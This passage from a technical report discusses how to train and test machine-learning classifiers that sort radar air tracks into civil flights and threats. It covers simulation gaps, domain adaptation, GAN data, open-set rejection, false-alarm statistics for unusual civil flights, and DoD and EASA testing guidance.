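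For air tracks, a developer could vary position error, missed detections, tracker settings and the missile's shape and weight. The variation has to cover both classes. In the earlier example, straight civil tracks from a real radar showed an apparent acceleration of about 4.9 m/s². If the developer varies only the simulated threats, with position errors from 0 to 100 m, their apparent acceleration ranges from 0 to 9.8 m/s². A flexible classifier can then learn that tracks very close to 4.9 m/s² are civil and all others are threats. In service, every straight track is close to 4.9 m/s², so the classifier labels straight-flying threats as civil despite the wide variation in training.

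Randomisation also can't include an effect that nobody thought to program, and combinations of changes can still reduce accuracy. DroneShield-AI's simulation had variable wind, position noise and random gaps. Under familiar conditions, its program for recognising the behaviour of single drones scored 94.9%, and its program for swarms scored 98.5%. When several conditions changed together, both scores fell to between 60% and 62%, compared with 25% for guessing. Those tests also used simulated flights, so they did not include any other differences that a real radar would introduce.

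### Aligning simulated and measured features

Domain adaptation uses unlabelled measured data to adapt a classifier trained on simulations to the real radar. In a common version, one network converts each track into features, and a second network predicts from those features whether the track was simulated or measured. Training adjusts the first network so that the second fails, while a classifier learns the classes from the labelled tracks.

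Domain adaptation can work well when the training and test data differ only in signal quality. *Signal Classification Recovery Across Domains Using Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) trained a network on strong simulated radio signals and applied it to weaker ones. With several adaptation methods, the network performed nearly as well as one trained on the weaker signals. According to the study, the simulated signals had simple features, which made near-perfect scores easier to achieve.

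The method fails when each class has its own source, as when a developer has three measured airliners and three simulated missiles and aligns the sources by subtracting each source's average speed.

| Source and class | Speeds (m/s) | Source average | Speeds after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured civil | 220, 230, 240 | 230 | −10, 0, +10 |
| Simulated threat | 290, 300, 310 | 300 | −10, 0, +10 |

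Before alignment, a threshold at 265 m/s separated the classes perfectly. After alignment, the two sets are identical and no threshold works. A neural network would align the sets less crudely, but its training has the same conflict, because one part rewards separating the two groups and the other penalises it.

Adding simulated airliners does not fully solve this. Suppose half the simulated tracks are civil and half are threats, while all the measured tracks are civil. If the features of the two sources have exactly the same distribution, the classifier must label the same share of each source as threats. A classifier that labels every simulated track correctly therefore labels half of the measured civil flights as threats.

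Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a general limit of this kind:

error on simulated data + error on measured data ≥ ½ (d_class − d_feature)²

Here d_class is the distance between the class shares in the two sources, and d_feature is the distance between their features after alignment. Both run from 0 to 1, and the limit applies when d_class is at least as large as d_feature. With one source per class and perfect alignment, d_class is 1 and d_feature is 0, so the limit implies that the two error rates add up to at least 0.5. They actually add up to 1, because the classifier labels the same share q of both sets as threats, missing 1 − q of the simulated threats and raising false alarms on q of the measured civil flights.

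Zhao and colleagues also saw accuracy fall in practice when they adapted networks between collections of handwritten digits and house numbers in which the shares of each digit differed. Accuracy on the new collection rose during the first few rounds of training and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the original kept rising. A radar developer who tracked only accuracy on simulated data would miss such a decline.

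Other theoretical work reached similar conclusions. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls such methods "fundamentally flawed" when class proportions differ between sources. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) constructs a case in which adaptation does worse than guessing, even though ordinary training on the labelled source works. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) also gives examples where ordinary training does better than adaptation, and proposes measuring how much the two sources overlap.

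It is safer to base the alignment only on simulated and real tracks of the same class. If simulated airliners average 230 m/s and the radar reports 240 m/s for the same flights, the developer can add 10 m/s to every simulated track, including the missiles, which preserves the speed difference between the classes. The correction assumes that the radar distorts missile tracks in the same way as airliner tracks, which may be false for a tracker that lags behind sharp turns. *Multi-Level Heterogeneous Knowledge Transfer Network on Forward Scattering Center Model* (2025) uses a more elaborate method for radar images, designed to preserve class differences and to stop the plentiful simulated data from dominating. But the method uses measured images of the targets, which a developer may not have for threats.

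Another approach is pseudo-labelling, in which a classifier labels the measured data and is then trained on those labels. *LAA3D* (2025) tested this on aircraft in camera images. Detection of small drones improved, but detection of helicopters stayed close to zero. Fine-tuning on real images with correct labels improved results much more. One likely reason for the helicopter failure is that a detector that finds no helicopters produces no helicopter labels to learn from. Similarly, a threat classifier that labelled live missiles as civil would learn to repeat the mistake.

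### Generated examples

A generative adversarial network (GAN) produces new examples that resemble existing ones. One network generates examples, a second is trained to distinguish them from the originals, and training continues until the second network can no longer reliably tell them apart. A GAN can easily increase the number of examples, but the new ones can be wrong in ways that affect classification.

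Kulhandjian and Aslanyan compared several ways of enlarging a set of 300 simulated micro-Doppler spectrograms for each of four known classes. Each method added 1,000 examples per class.

| Method | Accuracy on known classes |
|---|---|
| Nothing added | 84.6% |
| Copies with added noise and small shifts | 91.0% |
| Ordinary GAN | 78.0% |
| GAN with physical constraints | 91.1% |

The ordinary GAN made the classifier worse. Kulhandjian and Aslanyan attribute this to spectrograms whose rotor signals did not match their class labels. Their improved GAN was given the number of rotors, blade length and rotation speed, and training penalised it when a spectrogram's frequencies did not match these values. This reversed the decline, but the classifier scored only 0.1 points higher than it did when trained with noisy and shifted copies of the originals.

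In *Motion Classification using Kinematically Sifted ACGAN-Synthesized Radar Micro-Doppler Signatures*, Erol, Gurbuz and Amin (2020) recorded 14 people performing eight activities, such as walking, sitting and falling. They used a GAN to generate more signatures and discarded those that did not correspond to physically possible movements. A classifier trained on the remaining signatures reached 93% on through-wall recordings of a new person at another location. The filtering improved the result by 9%.

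Physical filtering removes impossible examples, but it can't supply behaviour that is absent from the original data. Erol and colleagues had recordings of all eight activities before they generated any examples. Suppose instead that a GAN learns from airliner tracks that never descend faster than 15 m/s. A filter would keep a 35 m/s descent because it is physically possible, but training makes the GAN less likely to produce one because it differs from all the originals. The developer could make the GAN generate faster descents by setting the rate as an input, but the recordings contain no information about how pilots turn or change speed during such a descent. That information must come from pilots, accident records or a flight simulator.

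The same limit applies to GANs that make simulated radar images look like measured ones. Camus and colleagues report that such methods reached almost 95% accuracy on ground vehicles, but that GANs could not refine images of classes absent from their training data. A GAN that learned to add realistic effects to simulated airliners might therefore fail on simulated missiles.

Checking generated examples is difficult too. Researchers often add them to the training set and see whether accuracy rises. In *MFN Decomposition and Related Metrics for High-Resolution Range Profiles Generative Models*, Brient, Velasco-Forero and Kassab (2026) warn that a classifier can score well by using noise or weather instead of features of the object. Rain changes a range profile, for example, so a classifier could learn which recordings came from wet days. Their method splits each profile into the object's extent,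 its smoothed main peaks and the remaining noise, so that researchers can compare generated and measured profiles on each part.

They also suggest training classifiers on only the extent and the main peaks. This might remove some source traces from a threat classifier, much as the smaller input did in Gothenburg. It would not correct a peak misplaced by an error in the missile's shape model.

### Learning from a few examples

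Transfer learning starts with a classifier trained on plentiful data and adjusts it with a few examples from the new task. In *Cross-Aircraft Flight Phase Classification Using ADS-B Data and Transfer Learning*, Kiefer and Alemany (2026) tried this on two US Air Force training aircraft. They trained a neural network to recognise phases of flight from ADS-B tracks of the Diamond DA-20, a light piston aircraft. They then applied it to the T-6 Texan, a much more powerful turboprop, both directly and after further training on a limited number of T-6 flights. The further training improved accuracy significantly.

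This is a fairly easy kind of transfer. Both aircraft fly training sorties, both sets of tracks come from ADS-B, and the label "climb" means the same thing for the faster aircraft. The network also did not have to identify the type of aircraft. An armed force might similarly adapt a classifier from its own cruise missile to an opponent's, but it would need some labelled tracks of the opponent's missile.

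The method may be more useful for unusual civil flights, because developers can obtain examples of them. A radar operator could record 50 flights by a local parachute club or survey company and add them to the civil class. The flights should come from several aircraft and days, or the classifier may learn to recognise one aeroplane.

Few-shot learning aims to recognise a class from a handful of examples. Bi and colleagues gave a large language model between 1 and 20 labelled range profiles per class, each reduced to at most ten peaks. Needing so few examples is attractive for threats, but the examples have to cover enough viewing angles.

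*Polarimetric Scattering-Structure Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot HRRP Recognition* (2026) tests this directly by giving the classifier one, three or five measured profiles per class, mostly of ships, from one 60-degree sector of viewing angles. The classifier must then identify profiles from a different sector, centred 120 degrees away. A defender could face a similar problem after recording one missile as it flew past, if the next one came straight at the radar.

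With so few examples, a classifier can easily learn coincidences. A trait that occurs in half of all tracks has a 1 in 32 chance of appearing in all five examples of a threat. Among 100 such independent traits, about three will appear in all five, and the classifier cannot distinguish them from relevant ones. If the five examples share a radar or a simulator, the source trace will always appear in all five.

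### Giving rare examples more weight

A developer can make errors on rare examples count for more in training. Developers often weight each class by one divided by its number of examples. With 980 civil tracks and 20 threats, an error on a threat then counts 49 times as much as an error on a civil track. The same method can give more weight to orbits or steep descents within the civil class if someone has labelled them.

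Focal loss is an alternative that concentrates training on the examples the classifier gets wrong, so it needs no list of rare flights. It multiplies each example's loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the classifier gave to the correct class. With γ = 2, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 1% of its weight, while one with p = 0.1 keeps 81%.

Evidence for either method in this field is weak. DroneShield-AI combines class weights, focal loss with γ = 2 and generated data, but its results do not separate the effects of the three. Gingrass and colleagues' better results on rare flight shapes also came from several changes at once.

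Reweighting cannot help with a type of flight that is absent from the training data, because there are no examples to weight. If the data contain one emergency descent and the developer gives it a weight of 1,000, the classifier may memorise that flight, including its route and altitude. Heavy weights also magnify labelling mistakes. Focal loss is especially vulnerable to these because it gives more weight to tracks whose labels the classifier rates as unlikely, which include mislabelled tracks that it classifies correctly.

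The weights also change the classifier's probabilities. Counting each threat 49 times has the same effect as training on equal numbers of threats and civil tracks, so the developer has to divide the resulting odds of a threat by 49 to return to the original class prior, before any correction for the prior in service. If all the threats are simulated, weighting them more heavily also increases the influence of any traces the simulator leaves in the data.

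### Letting the classifier answer "unknown"

Open-set methods allow a classifier to reject a track that fits none of its classes. The classifier could then label an unusual civil flight "unknown" instead of "threat".

Stewart-Burger (2023), in *Classification of Synthesised ISAR Images of Small Complex Targets*, tested a way to detect unknown objects, using simulated radar images of small targets including a multirotor drone, a generic cruise missile and a model aircraft. The network identified each object and redrew the input image. If the redrawn image matched the original poorly, the program labelled the object unknown. With two known and two unknown classes, the F1 score was above 0.9 when the signal was at least four times as strong as the noise.

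This is encouraging, but the same software simulated all the objects, and their shapes were very different (one was a flying saucer). Telling an unfamiliar business jet from familiar airliners would be harder, and a measured image might match poorly just because the network was trained on simulated images.

Kulhandjian and Aslanyan's detector was close to guessing with two unknown drones, and it did even worse when the racing drone was the only unknown type. In that experiment, its AUC was 0.25, so it usually rated the racing drone as more familiar than the objects it had been trained on. Its accuracy on the known classes was 93.9%.

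Setting a detector to reject more unfamiliar objects also makes it reject more familiar ones. The next table gives estimates of this effect for detectors of different quality, assuming that the scores of familiar and unfamiliar tracks follow bell curves of equal width. The last column is for an airport radar with 6,532 familiar tracks an hour, the number in the earlier example, if operators have time to check 20 of them.

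| AUC of the detector | Familiar tracks left unanswered if it catches 90% of unfamiliar ones | Unfamiliar tracks caught if only 20 familiar ones an hour go unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 86% | Under 1% |
| 0.80 | 54% | 6% |
| 0.95 | 15% | 34% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 71% |

Even with an AUC of 0.95, which would be a good result in most papers, the classifier gives no label to 15% of familiar tracks, or nearly 1,000 an hour at this airport. If unlabeled familiar tracks are limited to 20 an hour, about two-thirds of unfamiliar tracks still receive an ordinary label, which may be wrong.

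Operators also cannot tell from an "unknown" label why a track is unfamiliar. A police aircraft circling a town and a new type of attack drone could both receive that label. Operators would have to distinguish them using a radio call, a camera or a flight plan in the time remaining.

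## What test would show how often civil flights are misread?

Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 100,000 civil tracks, of which 200 come from unusual flights. The classifier raises false alarms on 0.1% of the ordinary tracks and 40% of the unusual ones. That makes about 100 false alarms on ordinary flights and 80 on unusual ones, so the classifier labels 99.82% of the tracks correctly.

This accuracy would hardly change if the classifier handled unusual flights much better or much worse, because they make up only 0.2% of the tracks. It would be 99.90% with no false alarms on them and 99.70% with a false alarm on every one. Yet unusual flights account for 44% of the false alarms here. A smaller random sample of 1,000 tracks would have about a 14% chance of including none of them.

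Developers therefore have to collect unusual flights deliberately and score them separately. They can still calculate the overall error rate by weighting each group's error rate by the group's share of real traffic: 0.998 × 0.1% + 0.002 × 40% = 0.18%.

### From rates to daily alarms

The airport drone-surveillance radar in the review by Ahmad and colleagues formed an average of 6,532 tracks an hour, which would be about 157,000 in 24 hours. An error rate of 0.18% would then produce about 280 alarms, or one every five minutes. Few of them would involve civil flights, because most of the tracks came from birds, vehicles and other harmless objects.

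The number of flights can be far smaller. The operator of Lommis, a small Swiss airfield without a control tower, recorded 447 flights in March 2025, or about 14 a day, according to Fustagueras and Waltert's *Aerodrome Movement Monitoring Using ADS-B Data*. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean one false alarm about every ten weeks, while a rate of 40% would mean about six a day. The higher rate is possible at such an airfield if the classifier learned mostly from airliners. Student pilots often take off, fly a rectangle around the runway and land again, which airliners seldom do.

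One flight can also produce several tracks. A distant radar may lose a light aircraft each time it lands and start a new track each time it takes off, so a lesson with six circuits could produce six tracks. If each track had a 40% chance of causing a false alarm, and the errors were independent, the lesson would have a 95% chance of causing at least one (1 − 0.6⁶). If the classifier gave all six tracks the same label, the chance would be 40%. The rate per track doesn't show which figure is closer, so the test should also count the flights that caused at least one false alarm.

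### How many flights are enough?

If a classifier raises no false alarms on n independent flights, its true false-alarm rate could still be above zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate p at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If none of 200 civil flights raises a false alarm, the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/200), or about 1.5%. Showing at the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% requires about 3,000 flights (ln 0.05 / ln 0.999) without a false alarm. When the number of flights, n, is large, the bound is close to 3 / n.

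Even a good classifier may fail this test. If its true false-alarm rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of classifying 3,000 flights without one. With one false alarm, the developer would need about 4,700 flights to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

Serious failures are much easier to find. If the classifier raises false alarms on 40% of parachute flights, there is a 99.4% chance of at least one false alarm in ten such flights. Eight false alarms in 20 flights would put the true rate between about 19% and 64%. A developer who can run only 20 flights of each kind should still test them, because the results can reveal a serious weakness even though they cannot show that a classifier is reliable.

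The formula counts independent flights, and copies of one flight are not independent. Suppose a developer takes one emergency descent, adds different random radar noise 3,000 times and gets no false alarms. This is good evidence that radar noise does not cause false alarms on that descent. But the developer has tested only one flight, and with n = 1 the upper bound is 95%. Another crew might descend more steeply or leave the airway before descending, and the 3,000 copies don't test either case. Overlapping pieces of one track are not independent either.

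### Unusual flights in the archives

ADS-B archives contain many real unusual flights, but somebody has to find and label them. The emergency collection described earlier is small, though larger ones exist for less dramatic manoeuvres.

In *Training a Machine Learning Model to Detect Holding Patterns in Aircraft Trajectories*, Olive, Basora and colleagues labelled holding patterns, the racetrack-shaped loops that aircraft fly while waiting to land. They cut arrivals at European airports into six-minute pieces and used a neural network to group pieces with similar turns. They then reviewed the whole dataset by hand and corrected the labels.

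Several people did the labelling, each with their own definition of a holding pattern, and their definitions may have changed as they worked. Olive and colleagues suggest that this variety can help training, but it is a drawback in a test because a doubtful label can put a flight in the wrong group.

Fustagueras and Waltert labelled 695 circuits by inspecting tracks from Lommis and other small Swiss airfields. They kept some oddly shaped but legitimate circuits, which makes the collection more useful for testing. They excluded low-quality pieces of track, so the collection probably contains fewer gaps than live data.

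For each collection, the next table gives the upper bound on the false-alarm rate if a classifier raised no false alarms and the examples were independent.

| Collection | Examples | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies with a cabin pressure problem or cracked windshield | 31 | 9.2% |
| Holding patterns, London City | 50 | 5.8% |
| Holding patterns, Paris Charles de Gaulle | 78 | 3.8% |
| Circuits, small Swiss airfields | 695 | 0.4% |
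| Holding patterns, London Heathrow | 13,680 | 0.02% |

(The table leaves out Dublin, where the published number of holding patterns does not match the published percentage.)

The true bounds are higher, because many examples are related. If the average training flight contributed five circuits, the 695 circuits would come from 139 flights and the bound would rise from 0.4% to 2.1%. According to Olive and colleagues, aircraft hold near Paris only in exceptional conditions such as fog, so the 78 patterns there may come from a few days.

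The Heathrow collection is large because holding there is routine. The data contain about 35 holding patterns for every 100 arrivals, so a classifier trained on Heathrow traffic would have had many examples to learn from. Good results on these flights would be little evidence of how well it handles rare ones. Before calling a test flight unusual, the developer has to check how often similar flights appear in the training data.

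A program could search for more examples, but a person would need to check the results. Olive and colleagues trained a network to identify holding patterns at some airports and tested it on others. On Dublin arrivals, 84% of the pieces it labelled as holding were correct, and it found 70% of all holding pieces. On Paris arrivals, where holding is rare, only 35% of its holding labels were correct. Some errors are probably about where a pattern starts or ends, but a developer who used the Paris results unchecked would fill the "unusual" group largely with ordinary flights.

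Examples of other kinds of flight are scarcer. Olive and colleagues also tried their network on practice go-arounds and aerial surveys, but had too few of them for meaningful statistics. These collections don't cover aerobatics, firefighting or parachute drops.

Archives also miss some flights completely. Of the 648 flights that the operator of Lommis recorded between January and March 2025, 202 had no ADS-B data in the OpenSky archive, so a test based on archived flights would leave them out.

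### Replaying a flight through a radar model

The method described earlier for training, which takes a path from an ADS-B archive and simulates only the radar, can also produce test tracks. It takes five steps:

1. Place the radar at a chosen site and calculate the distance, bearing and elevation of the aircraft at each radar scan.
2. Remove the scans in which terrain or the horizon would hide the aircraft, and a realistic share of the others.
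3. Add measurement errors that match those of the real radar.
4. Run the detections through the same tracking software that the radar uses.
5. Run the classifier each time the track updates, and save every label it gives.

The developer should start from the original broadcasts instead of a cleaned dataset. Fustagueras and Waltert filled gaps by repeating neighbouring values, which was reasonable for recognising circuits. In a replay, a light aircraft flying at 50 m/s through a 10-second gap could appear to stop and then jump 500 m. A false alarm on that track would result from the filling method rather than from how the aircraft flew.

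Developers can check the replay with ordinary flights that the radar has also recorded. If the classifier raises false alarms on 0.1% of the real tracks and 5% of the replayed ones, the radar model probably causes most of the difference. Developers would then need to correct the radar model before using it to test unusual flights.

Replay works best for classifiers that use only motion. The archive contains no radar echoes, so replay cannot reproduce the aircraft's radar cross-section, micro-Doppler or range profile. The developer could calculate an echo from a shape model, but would also need to know which way the aircraft was pointing. The data that Olive and colleagues used include position, speed, direction of travel and climb rate, but not bank angle. A survey aircraft circling at 60 m/s with a radius of 1 km banks at about 20 degrees in still air. The developer can estimate the bank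 angle from the turn, but gusts and the pilot's corrections would change the actual angle. In Ardon and colleagues' simulation, an angle error of half a degree reduced accuracy by 13 points.

Classifiers that use the echo therefore need to be tested on real flights past the radar. A developer could hire a survey aircraft and a parachute plane, and ask a crew to practise an emergency descent. Twenty flights of each kind, using several aircraft on different days, would reveal any very high false-alarm rates.

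Another method is to run the classifier on live radar without letting operators act on its labels, and identify the aircraft afterwards. This captures real echoes, clutter and tracking errors, but it is slow. If a radar tracks 1,000 civil flights a day and 0.2% are unusual, it will record two unusual flights a day, and collecting 3,000 would take more than four years. The developer also has to identify the aircraft that raised no alarm, because calculating the false-alarm rate requires a reliable count of all the civil flights.

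### What the results should include

Accuracy for the whole test would mix answers to different questions. The results should give the number of flights and false alarms for each kind of flight, and state how the developer obtained the tracks. A table of class and source makes missing data easy to see. This invented example describes a test set before any replay:

| | Measured by the radar | Generated by a radar model |
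|---|---|---|
| Civil | 99,800 ordinary tracks, 200 unusual tracks | Empty |
| Threat | Empty | 5,000 tracks |

Because two cells are empty, a classifier could score highly just by distinguishing measured tracks from generated ones. Replaying civil flights through the radar model would fill the top-right cell. The developer could then compare civil flights with threats from the same radar model, and measured civil flights with replayed ones.

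Filling the bottom-left cell requires radar recordings of real threats or stand-ins such as target drones. If the classifier detected all of 12 independent target-drone flights, the 95% upper bound on its rate of missed threats would be 22%, and that bound would apply only to that drone on similar paths. If the cell stays empty, the results should list the rate of missed real threats as "not measured".

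The test should also report false alarms and missed threats separately, at the same alarm threshold. A program that labels every track civil never raises a false alarm, so it would pass any test that used only civil flights. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed threats. For example, requiring a threat probability of 90% instead of 50% might cut false alarms on the 200 unusual flights from 80 to 20 but raise the share of missed threats from 4% to 25%. The developer should fix the threshold before the test and count "unknown" labels separately, because operators must still deal with those tracks.

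The time of each label matters too. The next table follows the 200 unusual flights in another invented example.

| Time since the track began | Labelled a threat at that moment | Labelled a threat at any time so far |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 60 | 60 |
| 30 seconds | 44 | 70 |
| 1 minute | 25 | 76 |
| 5 minutes | 8 | 80 |

A developer who scored only the label given after five minutes would report a 4% false-alarm rate. But the classifier had labelled 40% of the flights as threats at some point, and an operator might have acted on those labels. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had only about a minute to decide.

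The score at each time should include all 200 flights. If short tracks drop out, the score can improve only because the difficult ones are gone, as may have happened in NASA's test on radar tracks. For an emergency descent, the developer should also measure time from the start of the descent. By then the classifier may have labelled the aircraft correctly for an hour in cruise, but that does not help if it mislabels the aircraft during the dive.

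### What official guidance requires

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets rules for the operational testing of AI-enabled military systems. It covers the whole department, including missile defence, and focuses on supervised learning, the method that most track classifiers use. As internal policy, it binds the department's own organisations but not other countries' armed forces. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can approve exceptions for systems that the office oversees. By mid-2026 the department had begun using the name Department of War, and its *DoW Manuals & Publications* still listed the manual with no changes.

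Several of the manual's rules would support this test. Training and test data "should be operationally representative". Testers must also have an independent dataset that developers never see, with some examples unlike the training data. Test plans must "clearly define real and synthetic data included at the time of test" and explain how the test data relate to the training data. The manual also provides for simulation to help test "infrequent and dangerous conditions", which could include a replayed emergency descent.

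Keeping the independent data from developers prevents them from choosing a version that passed by luck. Suppose they try 20 versions of a classifier on the same 200 unusual flights, and every version has a true false-alarm rate of 2%. Each has a 1.8% chance of raising no false alarms. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one version raised none would be 30%. The developers could then report an upper bound of 1.5% for a classifier whose true rate is 2%.

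A test could follow these rules and still miss the problem with unusual civil flights. The independent dataset may contain real data, synthetic data or both, so it could consist of measured civil tracks and simulated threats. The test plan would have to identify the simulated data, but missing combinations, such as measured threats, would be obvious only if testers also sorted the data by class. The manual suggests drawing on existing scenarios, such as those for defence planning. A war scenario may contain little civil traffic, so testers might have to add sightseeing flights and survey aircraft.

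The manual requires test plans to include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, and others tailored to the system. It sets no maximum false-alarm rate for civil flights and no minimum number of unusual civil flights in the test. Suitable limits depend partly on what happens after an alarm, so a single limit for every system would make little sense. But a programme that reported 99.82% accuracy, without breaking it down by kind of flight, could provide the required measure without showing how often civil flights are misread.

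The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing earlier in development, but it describes itself as "consensus-based guidance" and so has less force than the manual. It warns that traditional comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible for many AI components", partly because small changes in input can change the outputs, which also depend on the training data in complex ways. Testers therefore cannot easily generalise from a few test flights. The guidebook recommends involving test teams early, which would give them time to collect data on rare civil flights.

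The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) regulates civil aviation, so its guidance does not govern military air-defence systems. Its advice on data is still useful because it is more detailed. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in 2024, covers systems that assist people or work with them. It distinguishes two properties of a dataset that are easy to confuse:

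- A representative dataset contains each kind of example in the right proportion.
- A complete dataset covers all the conditions in which the system is supposed to work.

Air-track tests need data that is both representative and complete. A representative sample gives the correct overall false-alarm rate, but in the example above only one in 500 of its flights would be unusual. To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing each operating parameter into ranges and counting the examples in every combination. Ten ranges each for speed, height, climb rate and turn rate give 10,000 combinations. A set of 100,000 civil tracks would average ten per combination, but airliners in cruise would be concentrated in a few, leaving many empty. Aviation experts would need to decide which empty combinations are impossible and which represent missing flights. According to EASA, MLEAP, a research project under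 the EU's Horizon Europe programme, proposed methods for checking completeness and dealing with such rare cases.

EASA is stricter about simulation than the Pentagon. For safety-related applications, it says test data "should be ideally collected from real data, complemented by synthetic data where appropriate", for example at the limits of an aircraft's flight envelope. It also lists collecting data from a single source as a possible cause of error. A test with only simulated threats would fall short of EASA's ideal, however well the classifier scored.

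The American manual forbids any "common instance" between the independent test data and the developers' data, and EASA rules out any "common data point". Read literally, both rules would allow neighbouring pieces of one flight to appear in both training and test data, provided the pieces did not overlap. Fustagueras and Waltert split their data this way. Their best network labelled 99.15% of the test pieces correctly, but other pieces of the same flights could have been in its training data. EASA's separate requirement for independently sampled data is a better reason to keep each flight entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data.

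EASA also asks developers for a mathematical limit on how much worse a model could perform in service than on its training data. One such limit is

gap < √{[d × ln(2N / d) + ln(1 / δ)] / N}

where N is the number of training examples, d measures how flexible the type of model is, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. With N = 100,000, d = 1,000 and δ = 5%, the limit is 23 percentage points, far too loose for a false-alarm rate. EASA acknowledges that limits of this kind are often too large for neural networks, and notes that developers can get limits from testing that do not depend on the model's complexity. The 3 / n rule is one of these. Both kinds of limit assume that the examples come from the same mix of flights as in service.

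The European guidance is a concept paper, not a regulation. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's plan for turning it into rules, names the 2024 paper as their basis. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications, and Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal would apply them to particular areas of aviation. A new version of the concept paper was open for comment until 12 August 2026 (EASA, 2026). In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggested asking developers whether their evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions". Regulators could ask the developer of a track classifier that question without waiting for the new rules.

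### If threats keep changing

An air-defence officer might object that no test set can represent future threats. Opponents buy new weapons and change their tactics, sometimes because they have learned how the defence works. Nobody can draw a random sample of next year's attacks, so nobody can put a statistical upper bound on the share a classifier will miss.

The objection is much weaker for false alarms. How often a given classifier misreads civil flights depends on the radar and the civil traffic, and developers can sample both. A new missile does not change how the classifier labels a parachute plane. But developers may respond to the missile by retraining the classifier or lowering its alarm threshold, and either change could cause more false alarms. They would need to repeat the civil test after each change, with some flights they had not used before.

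Civil traffic also changes. A war can close airspace and push airliners onto unfamiliar routes, and new kinds of survey drone may appear. The Department of Defense requires testers to plan repeat measurements as systems and threats change, and to detect changes in the incoming data promptly. For civil flights, this could mean checking every month whether the radar is detecting combinations of speed, height and turn rate that were missing from the test.

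Tests can still produce useful information about threats. Developers can vary a simulated drone's speed, height and path and record where the classifier starts to miss it. The results can show commanders where they need another sensor, although they don't show how often an opponent will fly that way. A single flight by a real target drone can also expose a fault if the classifier misses the drone under conditions in which it detects the simulated version.

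Developers could also fly simulated drones along the paths of real survey aircraft. If the classifier uses only motion and the two tracks are identical, it must give both the same label. Its false-alarm rate and missed-threat rate on these paths therefore add up to 100%, and more training examples cannot reduce that total. Operators would need other information to tell the aircraft apart, such as a radar echo, a flight plan or a reply from the pilot.
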